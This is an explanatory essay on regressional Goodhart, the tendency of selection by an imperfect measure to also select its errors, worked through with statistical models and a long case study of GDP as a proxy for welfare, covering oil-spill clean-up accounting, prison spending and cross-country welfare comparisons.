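# Regressional Goodhart: why choosing by an imperfect measure also chooses its errors, with GDP as the main example

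## How choosing by an imperfect measure also chooses its errors

Regressional Goodhart is a statistical effect that arises when someone picks the option that scores highest on an imperfect measure. That option tends to be good, but the measure also tends to overrate it. Suppose a basketball coach must pick one player from a crowd of strangers and knows only their heights. The tallest is a sensible pick, since height helps, but is rarely the best player. Garrabrant (2017), who introduced the term in the blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, pointed out that the best player at the time was only 6′3″, and that a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good.

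Scott Garrabrant works on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. The "Goodhart" in the term comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. The effect needs only a goal, a proxy, a gap between them, and selection, so it isn't specific to AI or basketball. The goal, V, is what the chooser wants. The proxy, U, is the measure the chooser uses in its place. The gap, X, is the proxy minus the goal, and it counts as noise when it is random and unrelated to the goal. Selection means choosing among existing options by their proxy values, rather than acting to raise the proxy.

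Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. People often use it to measure how well off a country is, which makes GDP the proxy and national welfare the goal. The gap between them is whatever GDP counts that adds nothing to welfare, minus whatever adds to welfare that GDP leaves out. Someone who ranks countries by GDP and picks the top one as a model is selecting on the proxy, as the coach does with height.

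### The additive model

The standard way to study the effect is to write the proxy as the goal plus the gap:

U = V + X

Suppose V and X each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are independent, so knowing how good an option is doesn't help predict the measure's error for it. The variances of independent quantities add, so Var(U) = Var(V) + Var(X).

The chooser sees U and wants to know what V to expect. To find out, take V and subtract some multiple b of the score, with b chosen so that the remainder has no correlation with the score. The covariance of V with U is just Var(V), because X is independent of V, and so the condition is

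Cov(V − bU, U) = Var(V) − b · (Var(V) + Var(X)) = 0

which gives b = Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). Since V and U are jointly normal, a remainder that has no correlation with U is also independent of it. The average of V − bU is therefore the same at every score, namely E[V] − bE[U]. Adding bU back gives the expected goal value of an option with score U:

E[V | U] = E[V] + (U − E[U]) · Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X))

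The fraction at the end is the share of the spread in scores (measured as variance) that comes from real differences between the options. If it is one half, an option that scores ten points above average is probably about five points better than average, and the other five points are the gap between its score and its true value. Moving a score towards the average in this way is called shrinkage.

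Even when a noisy measure is unbiased, its results need to be discounted. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results*, imagines a government program that runs trials of two thousand health interventions. The true quality of the interventions has a standard deviation of 1, and so does the noise in the trials. Each trial is unbiased, meaning that if the program repeated it a million times, the results would average out to the true quality. Yet when a trial gives a result of 4, the director should expect a quality of only 2. Unbiasedness concerns the average score at a given quality, but the director needs the average quality at a given score. Interventions with a true quality of 4 are extremely rare, and middling interventions that had a lucky trial are much more common, so most results near 4 come from the latter. The one-half discount applies to every trial in the program, whether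 or not anyone picks a winner, and it reduces the highest scores most in absolute terms.

Height is not an estimate of basketball ability, and the two have different units, so we can't find an error by subtracting one from the other. Garrabrant compares percentiles for such proxies: a typical member of the top 1% by height will rank lower in ability than a typical member of the top 1% by ability. Similarly, in the normal model, if both quantities are measured in standard deviations from their averages, the expected goal value is the proxy value times the correlation ρ between them. Dividing the standardised proxy by ρ puts it back into the form U = V + X, with an error X that is uncorrelated with the goal and has a variance of 1/ρ² − 1. A correlation of 0.71 then corresponds to an error variance of about 1, and a correlation of 0.89 to about 0.25. The additive model therefore applies more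 widely than it seems to, which is useful for GDP because GDP is measured in dollars and welfare has no agreed unit.

### The best of a hundred

Suppose 100 options have goal values with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the measure's errors have the same mean and variance. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, according to the table in Gwern Branwen's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The winning score therefore averages about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. By the formula, half of that, about 1.77, is goal value and the other half is error.

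An option picked at random has an expected error of zero, but picking the option that measures highest raises the expected error to 1.77. Picking directly by the goal would have given an expected goal value of 2.51.

The same calculation for other amounts of error gives the following, still with 100 options and a goal variance of 1:

| Error variance | Share of a score to believe | Winning score | Goal value of the winner | Error in the winner |
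| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 7.93 | 0.79 | 7.14 |

With an error variance of 0.25, the chooser loses only about a tenth of the benefit that perfect knowledge would have brought. The chooser loses most of that benefit when the error variance is 9, and the winner looks more than three times as good as the best option really is. Ranking these four measures by how good their winners look would put them in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

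So the winner's score overstates its value by a predictable amount. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulates 30 charities whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, adds estimation errors with a standard deviation of 50, and picks the charity with the highest estimate. Over ten thousand runs, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, or roughly 25% above the truth. The formula also gives 25%, because the expected true value is 0.8 times the score, which makes the score 1.25 times the expected value.

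The top scorer is also often not the best option. In the example with equal variances, the best of the 100 options has a goal value of about 2.51 and an average error of zero, so its expected score is also 2.51. That is about one point below the usual winning score, so a good option with a large positive error often outscores it. Branwen calculated that, with 100 options, two measures must have a correlation of about 0.91 for an even chance that the same option comes top on both. The example's correlation of 0.71 would give an even chance only with about six options. For any correlation below 1, the chance that the top scorer is the best option falls towards that of a random pick as the number of options grows.

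In this model the top scorer is still the best bet, because the expected goal value always rises with the score. The runner-up may well be better than the winner, but the scores make it more likely to be worse, and the chooser has no way of knowing which is true. Choosing from a larger pool does no harm either. In the equal-variance example, the winner has a goal value of about 1.09 with 10 options, 1.77 with 100, and 1.94 with 200. The error grows by the same amount, so the winner falls further short of its score, but the chooser still gets a better option. Branwen makes a related point about arguments of the form "the best at A is not the best at B, so A does not matter for B". Given enough candidates, the best at A will not be the best at B even when the two are almost perfectly correlated.

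The gap between an option's score and its true value changes the ranking only if it varies from option to option. A tape measure with its first two centimetres missing overstates every candidate's height by two centimetres, so a coach using it still picks the tallest. In the formula, a constant gap has zero variance, so the fraction equals 1 and only the average score shifts. A measure can therefore be badly wrong about the level of every option and still identify the best one perfectly. Errors that the options partly share fall in between, and titotal, citing the original analysis of the problem, notes that correlated errors reduce the overstatement. We can therefore learn little about GDP rankings from a list of what GDP wrongly counts or omits unless we also know how much those things differ from country to country.

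The advice to take the top scorer depends on the assumptions and can easily fail when they don't hold. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example. Let the goal have a variance of 1, and let the measure add or subtract exactly 10 with equal probability. An option that scores 10.5 almost certainly has a goal value of 0.5. An option that scores −8 almost certainly has a goal value of 2, since the alternative is −18, which practically never happens. The option with the lower score is therefore almost certainly better, and a chooser who knows how the errors work can recover the goal value of nearly every option. More ordinary departures from the assumptions matter more in practice. If some options have noisier scores than others, the noisy ones are overrepresented at the top. If the gap tends to be large where the goal is low, the slope of expected value on score gets flatter,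 and it turns negative once the covariance between gap and goal falls below −Var(V). The top scorer can then be expected to be worse than an average option. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how harder selection becomes first useless and then harmful if extreme errors are more common than extreme merit.

### Older names for the same arithmetic

Statisticians have long known most of this as regression to the mean. Whatever is extreme on one measurement tends to be less extreme on another that is imperfectly correlated with it. This happens even when nobody is choosing, and it runs in both directions. The tallest men are not the best players, nor are the best players the tallest.

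The optimizer's curse is the version closest to the example of the hundred options. Decision analysts estimate the value of each alternative and recommend the highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen alternative should be expected to fall short of its estimate even when every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest illustration, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. Error alone therefore determines which alternative is chosen. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, but the chosen alternative is still worth zero.

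In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman places the error in the forecast rather than the decision. The decision-maker chooses sensibly but then believes the estimate for the chosen option. Gelman's version involves many separate choices between two options. Taking the better-looking option each time is fine, but averaging the estimates for the chosen options makes the whole plan look better than it is. Gelman also accepts a reader's comparison with the winner's curse among contractors who bid for a job. The lowest bidder wins and is likely to be the one who most underestimated the cost.

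Bidders can lose money this way because the price they offer depends on the estimate. More generally, an inflated estimate can lead to a bad decision whenever the size of the expected benefit matters, for instance in deciding whether to do anything at all. In Smith and Winkler's illustration, an analyst who had to pay 0.5 to go ahead with the chosen alternative would usually pay it and get nothing in return.

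Lewis (2014) observes in *Why the tails come apart* that the fastest servers in tennis are good players but not the very best, and that the richest people tend to be clever but are not the cleverest. Lewis thinks that hidden trade-offs are common (very tall tennis players may lose agility, for example) but doubts that there is one behind every such case, and offers a more general reason. When two correlated quantities are plotted against each other, the points form an ellipse, which has no sharp corner at the top right, so its highest point and its rightmost point are different.

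Lewis also explains this by counting people. Imagine that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that the two are independent. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, they will probably be unremarkable in conscientiousness because there are so few of them. Several hundred people are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about ten of those should also be two above average in conscientiousness, which gives each of them a combined score of five. The top scorers in intelligence have a combined score of only about four each, so the richest person will most likely come from the larger group, even though the smaller group is richer on average.

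Lewis's essay wrongly states that when one factor explains half the variance in an outcome, someone four standard deviations above the mean on the factor should be about two above the mean on the outcome. The correct figure is about 2.8, because standardised values shrink by the correlation, which is 0.71 here, not by its square. The factor of one half applies to Neyman's trials, where quality and results are in the same raw units. Lewis's practical conclusion still holds that, without other information, one should bet on the player who is 6′11″ over the one who is 6′4″, but with less confidence.

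### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a statistical pattern is liable to break down when someone uses it to control things. Garrabrant's post separated four mechanisms that can cause such a breakdown, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, defined them more formally. In their model, a regulator cannot observe the goal and therefore permits only states of the world in which some metric exceeds a threshold. In the regressional form, the metric is the goal plus normally distributed noise, so above a high threshold the goal is predictably lower than the metric.

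The causal form arises when someone raises the proxy in a way that bypasses whatever connected it to the goal. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a teacher who raises pupils' grades by changing them, which does nothing for learning and makes the grades useless as a measure of it.

In the extremal form, selection reaches values of the proxy so extreme that its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Lewis's "too much of a good thing" is an extremal effect. More height eventually makes things worse, unlike in the regressional form, where it is still better on average however tall the candidates get.

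The adversarial form requires people or other agents with their own aims. Once they know which measure the chooser uses, they can make themselves score well on it, as when aspiring basketball players lie about their height. Garrabrant considers this the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law.

The classification is still in use. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites it for the distinction between a proxy that drifts harmlessly and an optimizer that seeks out the gap. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the regressional label to language models that adopt changes to themselves based on noisy test scores. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the forms often occur together, and that an adversary may work by making the ordinary regressional error larger.

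Garrabrant's post calls the regressional form "by far the most benign" of the four and also the hardest to avoid. The later paper drops the word "benign" and calls this form the most fundamental, because no inexact metric escapes it. The example of the hundred options supports calling it benign. If nothing else is wrong, the chooser should still take the highest score, but expect less of it and look for proxies that correlate better with the goal. A second measure with independent errors can show what the winner is really worth. These remedies don't help when changing the measure has no effect on the goal, or when someone lies to raise their score.

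Both judgements need some qualification. The effect appears when the proxy puts the options in a different order from the goal, as nearly all proxies in use do. Garrabrant's claim that it appears "every time the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same" is slightly too broad, because a proxy that differs from the goal by a constant, or that always rises when the goal rises, picks the same option as the goal would. "Benign" describes the model with independent errors and thin tails, and it compares choosing by the proxy with choosing at random. Even in that model, choosing by the proxy can do much worse than choosing by the goal itself. With an error variance of 9, the chooser loses more than two thirds of the available gain.

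## How an oil spill and a new prison enter GDP

Critics of GDP often say that it rises when something bad happens, because it counts spending on cleaning up oil spills and guarding prisoners as if it were extra prosperity. If so, GDP overstates welfare most in the countries with the most disasters and crime. The accounting rules support the critics' claim better for prisons than for oil spills, mainly because of who pays in each case.

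### What GDP was built to count

In 1932, during the Great Depression, the US Senate ordered a report on the national income. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2020), in *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting*, traces the order to Senator Robert La Follette, who wanted the government to spend money to end the slump and needed better data to decide where to spend it. The Bureau, which now compiles US GDP, adds that a lack of figures had already hampered economic planning in the First World War. The economist Simon Kuznets directed the work, and the Senate received the report, the Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), in January 1934.

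Kuznets defined national income as the market value of everything the country produced in a year, minus the materials and equipment it used up. GDP is "gross" because it doesn't subtract wear on equipment, and it covers production within a country's borders. Both measure production, mostly production for sale. Kuznets left out housework because it lay outside business life and nobody had a reliable way to value it. He also excluded the earnings of burglars and bootleggers, because he took the law as the best available evidence of what society considered harmful. He counted lawful activities if someone would pay for them, even when their benefit to society was doubtful.

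These omissions could distort comparisons between years. During the Depression, families did more for themselves and more people took odd jobs, so the production the report left out probably grew while the production it recorded shrank. Kuznets warned that leaving out odd jobs made the fall in income from 1929 to 1932 look somewhat larger than it was.

The report's best-known sentence is that a nation's welfare "can, therefore, scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". Kuznets wrote this because a total doesn't show how people share the income, and it leaves out how hard or unpleasant their work was. Neither reason concerns disasters or prisons. Shortly before this, he also wrote that income per head, adjusted for prices, helps show how economic welfare changes, and that comparisons between countries are valuable too. He seems to have regarded national income as a useful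 proxy for welfare, as long as people kept its definition in mind.

Robert Kennedy, then a senator running for president, made the more familiar version of the complaint about disasters and prisons. In *Remarks at the University of Kansas, March 18, 1968*, he told students that America's gross national product included air pollution, cigarette advertising, ambulances for road accidents, door locks and the jails for people who break them, the destruction of the redwoods, napalm and nuclear warheads. He said it left out the health of children and the strength of marriages. Gross national product is an older relative of GDP that covers what a country's residents produce, at home or abroad. Kennedy was right about most of the list but not all of it.

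### The accounting rules

GDP counts only final spending, which means purchases by end users. Suppose a miller sells flour to a baker for $1, and the baker sells the bread for $4. GDP rises by $4, the price of the bread, since adding the flour as well would count it twice. Accountants get the same answer by adding up what each business contributes, which is $1 from the miller (ignoring the cost of the wheat) and $3 from the baker. Adding up the wages and profits that the two businesses generate also gives $4. In terms of spending, the total is

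GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

where C is consumption by households, I is private investment, G is government spending on consumption and investment, X is exports and M is imports.

Anything that a business buys and uses up in production is intermediate spending, which this formula leaves out. Cigarette advertising is an example, so it doesn't belong on Kennedy's list. It adds to GDP only indirectly, for instance if it persuades people to buy more cigarettes. The same service can be final or intermediate depending on the buyer. Hiring a night watchman adds to GDP if a householder does it, but not if a shopkeeper does, because the watchman's pay then comes out of the shop's profit.

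Most government services have no market price, so accountants value them at what they cost to provide, including staff pay, supplies and wear on buildings. They treat the government as the final buyer on the public's behalf. Kennedy's jails and warheads enter the total this way. If a police force comes to cost twice as much but works no better, its contribution to GDP doubles, at least before adjustment for inflation.

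GDP also makes no deduction for things that people or storms destroy. It measures current production, so the Bureau of Economic Analysis doesn't subtract the value of the houses that a hurricane flattens, although the work of rebuilding them counts. Nature gets even less attention. Robert Repetto, an environmental economist at Yale, told Marketplace, an American business news programme, that the accounts treat buildings and equipment as assets but not fisheries. When a spill ruins a spawning ground, GDP doesn't fall at the time, though the lost catch may lower it for years. Kennedy's redwoods are a similar case, since the timber counts and the missing forest does not. The air pollution on the list has no price and never enters GDP, although the goods whose manufacture causes it do. (A 2025 revision of the international accounting standard deducts the using-up of natural resources, but from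 net domestic product, not from GDP.)

### A ledger for the Deepwater Horizon spill

On April 20, 2010, a blowout wrecked the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for the oil company BP in the Gulf of Mexico. About five million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July. BCA Research (2010), an investment research firm, estimated that BP spent around $6 billion on the clean-up in the first three months and that 46,000 people were working on it at the peak.

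The following ledger uses invented round numbers. It treats BP's Gulf business as part of the American economy and assumes that the clean-up workers would otherwise have had no work.

| Event | Amount | Direct effect on GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BP hires clean-up contractors | $10 billion | 0 |
| The government hires clean-up contractors | $1 billion | +$1 billion |
| BP repays the government and compensates victims | $6 billion | 0 |
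| Fishing and tourism lose output | $2 billion | −$2 billion |
| Birds, dolphins and marshes die | no price | 0 |
| Total | | −$1 billion |

The largest item, BP's spending on cleanup, adds nothing to GDP because BP is a business and cleaning up is one of its costs of producing oil. The contractors' wages and profits rise by $10 billion, but BP's profit falls by the same amount. If the government hires the contractors instead, it counts as a final buyer and GDP rises.

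Compensation moves money from one party to another without producing anything. The Bureau of Economic Analysis records BP's payments to people and governments as transfers, including those that reimburse clean-up costs. If the government hires a crew to clean a beach and bills BP, GDP goes up by the full cost, but it gets no direct addition if BP hires the same crew to clean the same beach, even though BP ultimately pays in both cases.

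The largest such transfer came in 2015, when BP agreed to pay $20.8 billion to the federal government and the five most affected states. The Bureau of Economic Analysis recorded the whole sum in one quarter, as a payment from business to government with an equal reduction in corporate profits. The settlement therefore had no net effect on gross domestic income, which is GDP measured by adding up incomes.

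Lost fishing and tourism did reduce GDP, but only slightly for the country as a whole. The Fiscal Times' *Oil Spill Has Little Effect on U.S. Economy* gives the value of the Gulf's commercial fishing as $661 million in 2008, about 0.005% of GDP, and more than two thirds of the Gulf stayed open to fishing. Tourism was a bigger business, but many people who avoided the Gulf went on holiday elsewhere in the United States. If a Pensacola hotel's guests drove to South Carolina instead, the hotel's owner lost money but national GDP fell little.

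Some Gulf hotels filled their empty rooms with clean-up crews. A family's holiday stay counts as final spending, but a crew's stay is a cost of the clean-up. If BP was paying, replacing families with crews lowered GDP, even though the hotels earned as much from the crews.

The total doesn't include the dead wildlife. If the animals and marshes were worth $20 billion to the public, the spill in the ledger would have made the country more than $20 billion worse off while lowering GDP by only $1 billion. GDP would then seriously understate the harm even though it fell.

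### What the clean-up workers would otherwise have done

If the workers leave other jobs to join the clean-up, the country loses whatever they were producing there. Suppose a clean-up costs $10 billion, all of it in wages, and that workers with other jobs were producing goods and services for consumers worth as much as their pay. The direct effects on GDP are then:

| Who pays | Workers otherwise idle | Workers taken from other jobs |
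| --- | --- | --- |
| BP | 0 | −$10 billion |
| Government | +$10 billion | 0 |

GDP rises in only one of the four cases, and even then the spill could lower it overall through lost fishing and tourism. When BP pays for the clean-up and the workers already had jobs, GDP falls by its full cost, which is roughly what critics of GDP would want.

Plenty of labour was idle at the time, with unemployment at 9.5% in July, according to PBS's *Unemployment Unchanged at 9.5%; BP Closer to Sealing Well* (2010). But BP was doing most of the buying. By July 5 it had spent $3.1 billion on clean-up, drilling to stop the leak, grants, claims and federal costs, according to The Fiscal Times. The Department of the Interior's *The Ongoing Administration-Wide Response to the Deepwater BP Oil Spill* (2010) reported in early June that the government's first bill to BP was for $69 million. The real clean-up was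 therefore probably closest to the top left of the table, where the direct effect is zero.

A spill can also affect GDP indirectly. A worker who was unemployed in April and has a wage in June will spend some of it on final goods, such as restaurant meals. BP's shareholders are poorer, but they probably cut their spending in America by less than the workers raise theirs. The extra spending could increase GDP when unemployment is high, but the size of the increase has no fixed relation to the cost of the clean-up.

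### Did the spill raise GDP?

The claim began as a cautious forecast in June 2010, when Michael Feroli, the chief US economist at the bank J.P. Morgan, expected the spill to have a minimal effect on the American economy and thought that GDP might, if anything, rise slightly. *Oil Spill May End Up Lifting GDP Slightly* (2010), a Wall Street Journal report, gives the reasoning. A six-month halt to deep-water drilling might eliminate more than 3,000 jobs and about 3% of US oil production in 2011, and fishing would suffer. But the clean-up had given work to about 4,000 unemployed people, and reports valued the whole effort at $3 billion to $6 billion.

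Most of those billions were BP's costs, so they can't simply count as a gain. The 4,000 newly employed people are better evidence of a gain, but a small one. The Picayune Item's *Oil spill's economic damage may not go beyond Gulf* (2010) reported that some clean-up jobs paid $15 to $18 an hour. At $18 an hour, 4,000 people working full time for a year would earn about $150 million, or 0.001% of GDP.

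The same newspaper quotes other forecasters who expected a loss. Some analysts thought the spill would take about half a percentage point off growth in the second quarter, and a Wells Fargo economist expected a loss of 0.2 points in the third. The newspaper equates half a point with $73 billion, which is much too high if the forecast was for growth at an annual rate, as is usual in the United States. The loss of output in the quarter would then be less than $5 billion.

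By 2013 the possible slight gain was being described as a large and definite one. James Boyce, an economist at the University of Massachusetts, wrote in *Limits to Growth* (Boyce, 2013) that the spill, "with clean-up and damage costs of $90 billion", had added about $300 to the average American's income. A few days later the anti-poverty charity Oxfam carried the passage on its blog, in *Oil spills, prisons and the madness of GDP*, and Green (2013) called it a powerful critique. Boyce got the $300 by dividing the full cost of the spill by the population. But damage is not production, compensation for damage is a transfer, and clean-up that BP paid for is an intermediate cost. The $90 billion is also 15 times the top of the range that J.P. Morgan had cited for the clean-up. Boyce is right that national income is a poor guide to what the spill did to people's well-being, and this broader point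 doesn't depend on the $300.

Katrín Jakobsdóttir, a former prime minister of Iceland, and Nicola Sturgeon, a former first minister of Scotland, repeated the claim in Time magazine in August 2026. In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* (Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon, 2026), they wrote that a country's GDP rises when loggers fell a forest and when someone cleans up an oil spill. Their version is more defensible than Boyce's because it concerns the clean-up and gives no amount. The clean-up does raise GDP if the government pays for it and the workers would otherwise be idle. The forest is a better example, since the timber sales count towards GDP and nothing is subtracted for the lost trees.

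The official figures can't settle the matter. The Bureau of Economic Analysis says that the spill's effects on fishing, drilling, travel and clean-up are embedded in the data behind GDP and "cannot be separately identified". A hotel's accounts, for example, show its takings but not what they would have been without the oil. J. Steven Landefeld, then the Bureau's director, nevertheless told Marketplace that a boost of the kind J.P. Morgan described was "simply an economic reality". He may be right that such a boost could happen, but the Bureau had not measured it.

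### Jobs along the Gulf coast

The closest thing to a measurement is a study of jobs. Aldy (2014), in *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, compared coastal counties in the five Gulf states with inland counties in the same states, before and after the spill. The inland counties serve as an estimate of what would have happened on the coast without the spill. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and employment in the main areas Aldy plotted did follow nearly the same path until April 2010. Aldy separately examined five Louisiana parishes (the state's counties) that depended heavily on offshore drilling, because the government's halt to deep-water drilling should have hit them hardest.

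The average effect on employment across the coastal counties was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 0.7% to a gain of 0.1%. In the five oil parishes, employment rose by 1.2%, or about 3,000 jobs, relative to the inland counties. Coastal Alabama gained 1.3%, also about 3,000 jobs. Florida's Gulf coast south of the Panhandle lost 2.7%, or about 50,000 jobs.

The regional differences fit this accounting well. The oil never reached that part of Florida, and very little clean-up work took place there, but tourists stayed away anyway and hotel employment fell by 4.7%. The Louisiana parishes had both the drilling halt and heavy clean-up spending, and they came out level or slightly ahead. Economists and industry groups had predicted that Louisiana would lose from 10,000 to more than 30,000 jobs because of the halt.

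The gains are less certain than the losses. When Aldy extended the data back to 2008 to allow for seasonal patterns, the increase in the oil parishes shrank to about zero, and most of Alabama's increase disappeared too. Florida's losses remained in nearly all the checks. In most versions of the analysis, wages rose by 2% to 3% in the oil parishes and by about 4% to 6% in coastal Alabama, which suggests that clean-up money increased the demand for labour there. Sales tax revenue in the oil parishes was 11% higher.

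These results make a local boost from the clean-up plausible, but they can't show that national GDP rose. The data exclude the self-employed, and therefore many people who fish from their own boats. Comparing the coast with inland counties also misses hotels on the Atlantic that gained visitors who would have gone to the Gulf. Aldy's three clear regional effects add up to a net loss of about 44,000 jobs, so the study gives little support to the idea that the spill raised employment, even in a year when millions of people were looking for work.

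### A prison and a school of the same price

Prisons fit the critics' argument better because the government pays for them. A state prison might cost $500 million to build and $50 million a year to run. The construction counts as government investment and adds $500 million to GDP over the years of building. After the prison opens, its running costs count as government consumption, and so does the wear on the building, which comes to $10 million a year if it lasts fifty years. The prison then adds $60 million a year to GDP for as long as it operates.

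A school with the same costs would contribute the same amounts to GDP, and so would a prison that nobody needed or one that turned petty thieves into violent criminals. As with the clean-up, these amounts are net additions only if the builders and guards would otherwise have been idle. If a state builds the prison instead of the school, GDP in those years doesn't change.

The two buildings may affect GDP differently later on. Pupils who learn more may earn more as adults, and people in prison can't do their old jobs. A prison that reduces crime could even lower GDP a little, because households would buy fewer locks. But these effects arrive slowly and are hard to separate from everything else in the economy, so they are little help in judging from this year's GDP whether the money was well spent.

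Boyce puts the cost of America's prisons at almost $40 billion a year, or $125 a person. Unlike the $300 for the oil spill, nearly all of this is final spending by governments, so it counts toward GDP. But it is only 0.3% of the $42,000 Boyce gives as the average income, so a country with no prisons would look only 0.3% poorer than an otherwise identical country with America's prisons.

Boyce adds that this spending doesn't make Americans better off than people in countries that imprison far fewer people. It might still make them better off than they would be with the same amount of crime and no prisons. Suppose the prison prevents burglaries and assaults that residents would pay $100 million a year to avoid. GDP records $60 million, so it understates the prison's value by $40 million. If the prison prevents only $20 million worth of crime, GDP overstates its value by $40 million. The error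 depends on how much crime the prison prevents, which the national accounts don't record.

### The dispute over defensive spending

Economists call this kind of spending defensive, because it prevents or repairs harm and brings no new benefit. In *Is Growth Obsolete?* (1972), William Nordhaus and James Tobin tried to remove it from the national accounts by building an experimental measure of economic welfare. The measure left out what they called "regrettables", things that people pay for only because they need them to enjoy something else. Their examples include commuting, police, sanitation, road maintenance and national defence. They estimated that such spending grew from 8% of gross national product in 1929 to 16% in 1965.

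Defence was Nordhaus and Tobin's main example. They argued that nobody wants an army for its own sake, and that people would be no worse off without one if there were no risk of war. The accounts also measure defence by its inputs, since nobody can observe how much security it produces. US defence spending rose from $0.5 billion to $50 billion between 1929 and 1965, and they thought it obvious that the country had not become a hundred times more secure. The world had become more dangerous and weapons more expensive. They held that a measure of welfare should count these changes as a loss, as it would bad weather.

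Defensive spending is very hard to separate from other spending, as Nordhaus and Tobin conceded. Landefeld asked Marketplace whether a roof is defensive spending against the rain, and heating against the cold. By that standard, food is defensive spending against hunger. Nordhaus and Tobin wrote that perhaps all our wants are "just regrettable necessities", in which case a measure that excluded them all would always be zero.

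In *Discussion of "Is Growth Obsolete?"* (Gordon, Abramovitz and Matthews, 1972), the Stanford economist Moses Abramovitz argued that national accounts should measure how much economic activity contributes to welfare, rather than whether people are better off than before. Meeting a threat from outside the economy is a real contribution and should count, and Abramovitz put defence in this category. By the same reasoning, cleaning up an oil spill should not count, because the oil industry created the need for it. Prisons are harder to classify because people disagree about how much crime has economic causes.

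Nordhaus and Tobin accepted that, once a threat exists, people may well be better off with regrettable spending than without it. The reply that a prison has value because it prevents crime is therefore compatible with their argument, but it exposes a weakness in the remedy. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units a year. One has no crime and consumes all 100. The other has criminals, spends 10 units on prisons that stop all crime, and consumes 90. Without the prisons it could consume all 100, but crime would do 30 units' worth of harm.

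| | GDP | GDP minus prisons | Consumption minus harm from crime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country without criminals | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Country with criminals and prisons | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| The same country without prisons | 100 | 100 | 70 |

GDP is 100 in every row. Subtracting prison spending correctly ranks the second country below the first, since its people are equally safe but have less to consume. The same subtraction would mislead a government deciding whether to close its prisons, because closing them would appear to raise welfare from 90 to 100 when it would actually lower it to 70. The last column is right for both purposes, but filling it in requires estimating how much harm crime does and how much of it prisons prevent.

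## Countries ranked by GDP: how far the top of the table misleads

Prison spending and oil spills distort a ranking of countries only to the extent that they differ between countries. To find out how much the total gap between GDP and welfare varies between countries, we need a second measure of welfare that covers many countries and has units comparable with GDP. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow built one. By their measure, GDP per head is an excellent proxy for welfare across the full range of countries but much less useful for ranking the richest few.

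### Choosing a country without knowing who you will be

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, imagine someone who must live a whole life as a random person in some country. That person might be rich or poor, might work long or short hours, and might die young. Jones and Klenow then ask what factor US consumption would have to be multiplied by to make someone indifferent between a random life in the United States and one in, say, France. If the factor is 0.92, French welfare is 92% of American welfare.

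Each year of life is worth a constant, plus the logarithm of that year's consumption, plus a value for leisure. The logarithm means that doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of utility whether they start rich or poor. Lifetime utility is the sum over all the years lived. In the simplest version of the calculation, the factor λ for country i is

log λ = u(i) · (e(i) − e(US))/e(US) + [log c(i) − log c(US)] + [v(i) − v(US)] − ½[σ²(i) − σ²(US)]

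where e is life expectancy, u is the average utility of a year of life, c is average consumption, v is the value of leisure and σ² is the variance of log consumption between people. The last term is a penalty for inequality. Under a logarithm, a poor person loses more from having a dollar less than a rich person gains from having a dollar more, so an unequal country offers a worse lottery than an equal one with the same average.

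In 2005, France's GDP per head was 67% of the American figure, and its consumption per head was only 60%. But life expectancy was about 80 in France and 77 in the United States, and the French worked 535 hours a year per person (counting people without jobs), compared with 877 for Americans. The standard deviation of log consumption was 0.42 in France and 0.54 in the United States, so the inequality term in the simple formula is ½(0.54² − 0.42²), or about 0.06. This makes France's lower inequality worth about 6% more consumption. The full calculation uses household surveys and makes fewer assumptions about how consumption is spread. It adds roughly ten percentage points each for longer lives, more leisure and lower inequality, which brings France to 92% of the American level.

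Western Europe rises from 67% of the American level to about 85%. Most developing countries fall, including China and much of Latin America, southern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Shorter lives alone reduce welfare by 15% to 50% in the developing countries that Jones and Klenow examined. This estimate is cautious because the formula values lost years at what a year is worth in the poor country itself. Where that value is very low, living to 50 instead of 80 makes little difference to the result. Valuing the lost years at the American rate would put the poorest countries much further behind.

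### How much of the variation is gap

Jones and Klenow report a correlation of 0.98 between GDP per head and their measure. For the 13 countries with detailed survey data, they report a median difference of about 35% between the two.

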